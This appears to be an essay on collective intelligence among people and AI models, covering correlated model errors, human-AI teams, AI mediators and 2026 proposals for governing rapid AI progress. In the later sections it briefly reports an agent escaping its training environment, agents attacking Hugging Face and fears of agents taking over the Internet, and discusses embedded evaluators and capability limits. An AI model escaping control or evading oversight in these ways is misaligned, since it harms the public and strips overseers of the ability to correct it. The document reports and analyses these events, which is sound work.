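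People who consult an AI model usually hope that it knows more than they do. If the source in this example is right 90% of the time, copying it on 30% of questions raises each voter's accuracy from 60% to 69%, so each has a good reason to do it. But when they all do, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 96%.

Copying does no harm if the source is at least as accurate as an independent majority would be. This condition is easy to meet on subjects that most people know little about. If 101 voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right only about 58% of the time, so they would do much better by copying a source that is right 90% of the time.

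### How often AI models make the same mistakes

People could keep more of their independence by consulting different models, if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

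Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used a standard formula for correlated votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 questions, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6. By the same formula, if 101 people each copied one of the nine models at random, their votes would be worth only about two independent ones.

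The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the members' errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. The nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Users are likely to misread both agreement and dissent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certainly right, but at least two of them dissent in 61% of cases. A user could therefore doubt a correct majority because a few independent advisers dissent, or become more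 confident in a wrong answer because correlated advisers share the mistake.

Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between four and six independent voters on these questions, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favors people because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake shared by most of them would count as correct.

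Newer models still tend to fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of June 2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. On 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, every model in the pool failed. A vote can't select an answer that no model has proposed, so no voting system could have been right on more than 87.3% of those science questions.

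Groups of models often fall well short of this limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. But the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

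Shared errors can also affect people who never consult a model. Kim, Garg and their coauthors simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With real language models, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings were unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but if the models make the same mistake about an applicant, applying to more firms won't help much.

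Copies of a single model vary even less. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. By the formula, such answers count as between one and two independent votes, however many there are. If agents copy themselves, as Evans and colleagues expect, the copies would therefore be poor at catching one another's mistakes. According to Chen, mixing models of similar quality works better. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation would make the nine judges count as 3.5 votes instead of 2.2, but leaves open whether adding people to the panel could achieve this.

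### Collective intelligence in small groups

Most groups that solve problems need to talk to one another, unlike Condorcet's voters. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether some groups are good at most tasks, as some individuals are. They put 699 people in groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called c, explained about 43% of the variation in scores. In the first of their two experiments, c also predicted how well a group played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

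The members' own intelligence correlated only weakly with c (0.15 for the group's average score and 0.19 for its highest). Groups did better if their members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41 for unequal speaking turns).

Evans and colleagues cite this study in support of their social view of intelligence. It gives less support to the hope that groups with a high c are also wise, because in the first experiment c was closely related to a group's scores on visual puzzles (0.86) and typing (0.80), but much less closely to its score on moral reasoning (0.42).

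Researchers still dispute whether c exists. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. They also found that the way a group works together predicts its collective intelligence better than the skill of its members. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed the attempts to reproduce the evidence for c and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed.

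Most of the studies were too small to detect the effects reliably, and the independent teams often used different tasks, so this pattern doesn't show that the original team did anything wrong. The meta-analysis doesn't settle the dispute either. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that it included only the team's own studies, about half of which had been published. They also cite a study by Bates and Gupta, in which the members' average intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In Rowe and colleagues' own experiment with 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the data better than one, but the sample was too small to show that two is the right number.

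Results for groups that communicate online also conflict, which matters because people mostly work with AI through text. In a follow-up by the original team, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a single factor explained 41% of the variation among groups that used only text chat. But Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no such factor in groups that worked by computer.

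The original team has since refined its theory. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 22 studies and now divide collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning. The explanation of what makes a group intelligent also needs more work. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cautions that the eye test may be poor at telling people apart because many score near the top.

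### When people and AI work together

The studies of c involved only people. For teams of people and AI, the central question is whether the team does better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

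The team's results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 below the AI. The first two rows of the table come from one study in their collection, which used the same design for both tasks. The third row comes from a 2024 trial with the language model GPT-4, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

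| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing patients (physicians' median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and her coauthors suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed, so the result depended on how well that person judged when to overrule the AI.

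Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A reviewer corrects three of its five mistakes but also changes five correct answers to wrong ones, so the team gets 93 right, two fewer than the AI alone. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of the answers they change were wrong, which becomes harder as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They had AI agents find and read the studies, and checked a small sample of the agents' work themselves. The pattern was the same across 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, enough for the average team to beat about 70% of people working alone. But they did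 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results came with a test of the AI alone, and its difference from the earlier analysis's 0.23 could be due to chance.

Some teams do beat both of their members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. A conventional algorithm made a first recommendation, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. This combination scored about 10% higher than the better of two other versions, one without the language model and one without the person. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, because researchers might have divided it mainly on tasks that were easy to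 divide.

These results weaken one common reason for keeping people in charge, that a person and a machine together make better decisions. They don't weaken the case for using human review to prevent serious harm, because an average counts every error equally. If the three mistakes the reviewer caught would have killed someone and the five needless corrections only wasted an afternoon, the reviewer was well worth having. The experiments also measure a team's performance on a given task, so they can't show how valuable human control would be if the AI pursued the wrong goals.

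### Machines that look for common ground

Many political questions have no answer key. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helps a group find a statement its members can all endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
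2. One language model drafts group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them.
3. The participants rank four of the drafts and write criticisms.
4. The machine uses the criticisms to write four revised statements. The participants rank these too, and choose between the best first draft and the best revision.

In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, Tessler's team compared the machine's statements with ones written by human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, and the machine took dissenting opinions into account instead of just siding with the majority. The lead is modest, but the machine can write statements for thousands of groups at once, which human mediators can't.

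Tessler's team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. Groups of four or five discussed nine divisive questions in three weekly one-hour sessions in the spring of 2023, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). Unlike a real citizens' assembly, it had no phase for establishing facts or hearing experts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine only looks for common ground among people who already know the subject and doesn't inform them. A falsehood that every member of a group believes can easily end up in their joint statement.

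The machine's measure of success creates another problem, because a statement can win support by being vague. People can all endorse the sentence "The government should act on climate change in a way that is fair to everyone" and still disagree about a carbon tax. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the philosopher Volpe's criticism that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

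Mediators could produce an agreed list of disagreements for the group to discuss next, which could be more useful than a consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that common ground could include such a list. Polis, the tool that Taiwan has used, already works more like this because it doesn't reduce opinions to one statement. However, neither approach saves people much effort. According to *Habermolt* (2026), an AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

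The Habermas Machine's participants weren't making real decisions, so they had little reason to bargain hard or mislead the mediator. Polis has come closer to real decisions. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to ask residents what they wanted for the area's future, and nearly 8,000 people took part. AI tools from Google helped summarise the results. Officials can learn from such a consultation which ideas have broad support, but to show that the AI led to better plans, they would need to compare the results with those of a similar city that did the same thing without AI.

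### Accuracy, agreement and wisdom

The studies of model panels and human-AI teams mostly measured accuracy or performance on a set task. Woolley's team measured whether groups perform consistently across tasks. The Habermas Machine experiments measured agreement and which statements people preferred. None of them directly measured wisdom, which a group can lack even when it is accurate and united. For example, a town council and its AI advisers might correctly predict that a new flood wall will keep the town dry, and every resident might support it. The decision would still be unwise if the wall sent the water into a village downstream whose people had no say.

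*Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) describes wisdom as a way of coping with problems that can't be solved by calculation. In its account, some strategies deal with the problem itself, such as following a rule of thumb or asking an expert. Others, called metacognition, manage those strategies, for example by recognising that the rule doesn't fit this case or that the experts disagree for good reason. The paper argues that AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition and proposes developing tests for it.

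Part of this is fairly easy to test, because a group that knows the limits of its knowledge should be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose two groups each answer 60% of a set of questions correctly, but one always claims to be 90% sure and the other 60% sure. A common score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first group scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Lower is better, so the second group wins although it is no more accurate. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on one unanimous verdict in eleven, so they would do badly on such a test if anyone treated their unanimity as certainty.

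Judgement about ends is much harder to test, because there are no agreed correct answers to score it against. Researchers could give groups a badly chosen goal, such as cutting the number of recorded burglaries, as in the example about Christiano's argument, and note which groups point out the flaw. To find out whether people and machines are wiser together, they would have to assign the task at random to people alone, AI alone and mixed groups. The judges should not know who wrote each plan, and should include people whom the plans would affect but who did not help write them.

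Some consequences would take years to appear, and judges with different values might still disagree about which plan was wisest. Developers could also easily spoil the test by training models on it, since the models could learn to question every goal and sound humble without judging any better. The researchers would therefore need new cases each time, including some in which the goal is sound and the wise course is to pursue it.

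## Proposals for a deliberate transition, 2004 to 2026

Nobody has a good test of whether a group chooses wise goals, but someone will still be choosing them if intelligence starts to grow very fast. Writers and AI companies disagree about who should choose and how soon they must decide. One of the earliest detailed proposals leaves much of the work of choosing to a machine.

### What people would want if they knew more

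*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is A but his "volition" is B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Someone who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would not be helping him.

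Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone alive. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that agree. Yudkowsky suggests three quantities for judging how far to trust each prediction:

- *Spread* is how uncertain the prediction is. For example, someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
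- *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict one another. Someone might complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

As these increase, the system should do less. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to predict, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely".

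The procedure is meant only as a starting point. The system would determine what people want to run the future, and could then replace itself with a different AI, a legislature or nothing. Yudkowsky preferred this to programming an AI with a fixed list of moral principles, because the programmers might get the list wrong and leave no way to correct it. People who regarded slavery as normal could have written a list that preserved it forever. He also thought programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he rejects the charge that building such a system means "declaring total war on the rest of humanity".

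People's wishes may not converge, however. Two people who know the same facts can still disagree about whether liberty matters more than safety, and more reflection might widen their disagreement. Yudkowsky says the system should then leave the options open. That is sensible, but the system could end up providing no guidance on the questions that divide people most. Shutting the system down is also safe only if nobody else is about to launch a less careful one.

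The choice of procedure can also determine the result. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, and suggested that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. If each member of the majority has a preference of strength 1 and each member of the minority has one of strength 7, the minority wins by 70 to 60. If the designers use a scale on which the minority's strength is 5, the majority wins by 60 to 50. Somebody has to choose the scale and decide how far into the future to extrapolate. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers choose the starting point, and thought that different reasonable starting points might or might not lead to the same final system.

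The hardest problem is checking the answer, because nobody can observe an extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky joked that the name could apply to a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets his waving leaves. Researchers could test a short-range prediction, such as what Fred will choose once he has looked in the boxes, by opening them. But Yudkowsky also wanted the system to predict far enough ahead to identify practices that later generations will consider crimes, and one of his examples was sending children to school. If the system classified this as a crime, people today could not tell whether that was a moral truth or a mistake.

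Yudkowsky wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to follow a person's volition while that person protested, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to meddle. He thought machines needed different rules, since a genie that grants a fatal wish isn't helping either. But the people who build the machine could also misjudge what others want and be too ready to interfere. The machine would consider everyone's wishes without holding a vote, and once it was running, only the machine would enforce its conclusions.

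### A long reflection, and decisions that cannot wait

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill want people to become wiser through their own reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent catastrophes. It should then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, before doing anything it can't undo. He called this second stage the long reflection. MacAskill defended a similar ideal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

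The reflection is easier to check than a machine's prediction, because people can follow the arguments, object to them and change their minds, and everyone can see if their views don't converge. Enforcing it is much harder, because one country that starts to settle other star systems, or one company that releases a new kind of mind, could decide the matter for everyone else. Only a very powerful institution could prevent this, and people might never be able to get rid of that institution. MacAskill recognised the paradox that people may have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open.

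An intelligence explosion would also leave much less time for reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments took 23 years after the first nuclear explosion to open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, they would have had to negotiate it in little more than two years to keep up as well as they did.

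Many people who expect superintelligence think that humanity only has to align it, and can then ask it to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view for three reasons:

1. Some problems arrive early. A group might learn to make a new biological weapon with AI that is not yet good enough to advise governments on how to stop it.
2. Some opportunities disappear early. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space while none of them knows who will get there first.
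3. Early decisions affect when people get good advice and whether they use it. A ruler who has already seized power with the help of AI may not want an honest adviser.

The examples are only illustrative, but the reasoning holds even if the superintelligence turns out to be perfectly aligned and wise. Decisions that can't wait have to be made with today's limited wisdom, so the argument best supports decisions that keep later choices open, such as banning a weapon or preventing a coup. Permanently dividing up the galaxy would be much harder to defend, and the argument doesn't show that people should settle their final values quickly.

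Urgent problems may also crowd out this kind of preparation. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found serious flaws in core Internet software that autumn. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, expects a series of such emergencies, with much AI policy made during them.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) argues for staying on the current course. He writes that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it is less strange than one might expect. People who are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a novel, and Altman expects them to keep adapting in this way. He predicts that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes, while AI and robots make intelligence and energy abundant. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will grow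 rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

Altman supports this by remarking that exponential growth always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true at every point on the curve, because if capability doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the years before it. But people's ability to adapt doesn't double every year. Altman also imagines AI doing ten years' worth of research in a month. At that pace, someone who retrained for two years would start work after 240 years' worth of research. People's record of adapting to slower change is weak evidence that they could cope with this.

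Altman does not think a good outcome is automatic. His plan has two steps, and each contains a large assumption. The first step is to solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. Yudkowsky saw the same gap between Fred's decision and his volition. Altman leaves the question of what people collectively want to a future public conversation. He also assumes that developers can solve alignment in time, although by his own account the takeoff is already under way.

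Altman's second step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". A low price doesn't guarantee that it won't be concentrated. If a day of expert work by AI costs one dollar, nearly everyone can afford some, but a company with a billion dollars can buy a billion days. And if people no longer earn wages, they need some other income to buy any at all. He hopes that people will create new jobs because they care about one another more than about machines, but this helps only if their customers still have money.

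Mowshowitz, who follows the AI industry closely, welcomed the openness of Altman's essay but found it falsely reassuring. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he says the default is "for everything to be not fine". Neither he nor Altman can prove his expectation. But gradual adaptation relies on people being able to correct mistakes after they appear, so it would fail if even one early mistake were irreversible.

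In its published principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company called the pause a "real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading company can stop, at least for a while. But OpenAI made the decision by itself, and rivals that kept training could gain on it.

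That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire Internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when studying these dangers in AI models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes they could now make good use of an extra year or two.

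His plan has three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. Amodei still opposes a complete halt because he thinks that authoritarian states would get ahead and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

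Critics doubt that the companies should write their own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's first essay gives this criticism some support, since he promises that developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, which would suit whichever company is ahead. That conflict of interest doesn't make the plan wrong, but it is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace.

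Chan and colleagues, who estimated that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast, address governments instead. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments:

- find out what is happening, by placing auditors inside companies and requiring reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing;
- prepare to constrain it, with a speed limit on capabilities, secure and isolated environments for research, ways to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements that each side can verify;
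- prepare society, with emergency plans and with tools that help citizens detect and contest harmful uses of AI.

The three parts depend on one another. A government can't enforce a speed limit without reports on progress, and emergency plans matter most if the limit fails.

The White House chose a much weaker, voluntary accord. President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration was considering whether to make it binding.

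### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Embedded assessors are the part of these plans that companies have started to carry out. They work inside a company with access similar to its employees', so they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

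Amodei compares the assessors to bank supervisors who sit among a bank's employees. The comparison is useful but overstates the assessors' power. Bank supervisors represent an authority that can punish the bank, while these assessors have access only because the company agreed to it. They can discover that a company has broken a promise and, within the limits on publication, tell the public, but reporting a dangerous training run doesn't stop it. Redactions can also severely limit what they report. METR had to leave out most of its strongest evidence about Anthropic's acceleration.

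### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

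The proposal differs from Altman's 2025 plan to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence widely. He now regards alignment as insufficient. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes his and Brockman's argument that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding.

Suppose a laboratory needs four months to reach each new threshold, and researchers need 12 months to develop safeguards for it. In two years, a laboratory that ignores the limits passes six thresholds, while one that waits for the safeguards passes two. Altman and Brockman want the rules to apply to everyone so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. But the chance to get ahead also gives every laboratory a strong reason to cheat, as in the case of the two fishing fleets.

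An agreement would need a measure that everyone accepts. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but thinks it is much better than counting compute, because laboratories now gain so much from using compute more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He shared the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight and offered to work on common measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on pretraining loss. Such a limit would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A laboratory could game it by leaving some kinds of text out of pretraining, getting a worse score, and teaching the model the same material later.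 A usable limit would therefore need several measures and somebody outside the companies to check them.

Altman and Brockman do not name such a checker. Constantin notes that they also don't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. In a commentary with the same title as their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, but the proposal restricts nobody until someone fills in the missing parts.

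| Proposal | Enforcement | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | OpenAI's own decision | None |
| White House accord | The companies' controls, auditors and boards | Indirect, through the government |
| Embedded assessors | Bad publicity | Can read what the assessors publish |
| Amodei's outline for legislation | Law, if legislators pass it | Indirect, through elected legislators |
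| Chan and colleagues' list | New laws and international agreements | Indirect, plus tools to contest harmful uses |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Not specified | "Society" decides how far AI may exceed people |

The last entry repeats a promise from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the limits and goals of such systems should be set democratically, as The Decoder reported. A citizens' assembly, perhaps with an AI mediator, could advise on how much proof of safety to demand at each threshold, but it would need a law to make companies follow its advice. Even a good American law would give a vote to only about 4% of the world's people, although the result would affect everyone.

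### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of these companies argued publicly about whether people should ever let AI decide for them. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman warned in an interview that control could pass to AI accidentally or deliberately, and called handing it over a "terrible idea". A week later, Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

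Amodei rejected this account of his views, but Axios stood by its report. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

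There are also arguments for the opinion that Axios attributes to the employees. Davidson has argued that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and in the trial with GPT-4, physicians who could overrule the model diagnosed patients less accurately than the model did alone. If the same were true of treatment, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths. Unlike a diagnosis, however, a choice about what a society should aim for has no right answer that people can check afterwards.

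Amodei's distinction works well for a car but less well for larger tasks. A hospital might let AI read its scans, then decide which patients get a bed, and then plan how many beds to provide. A health ministry might let similar systems decide which hospitals to close. Each of these is a task, and together they make up a large part of health policy. Asking whether people can still reverse a decision to hand a task to AI would be more useful. A city's residents can vote to take driverless cars off its streets, but they can't easily take hospital planning back from AI once people no longer know how to do it.
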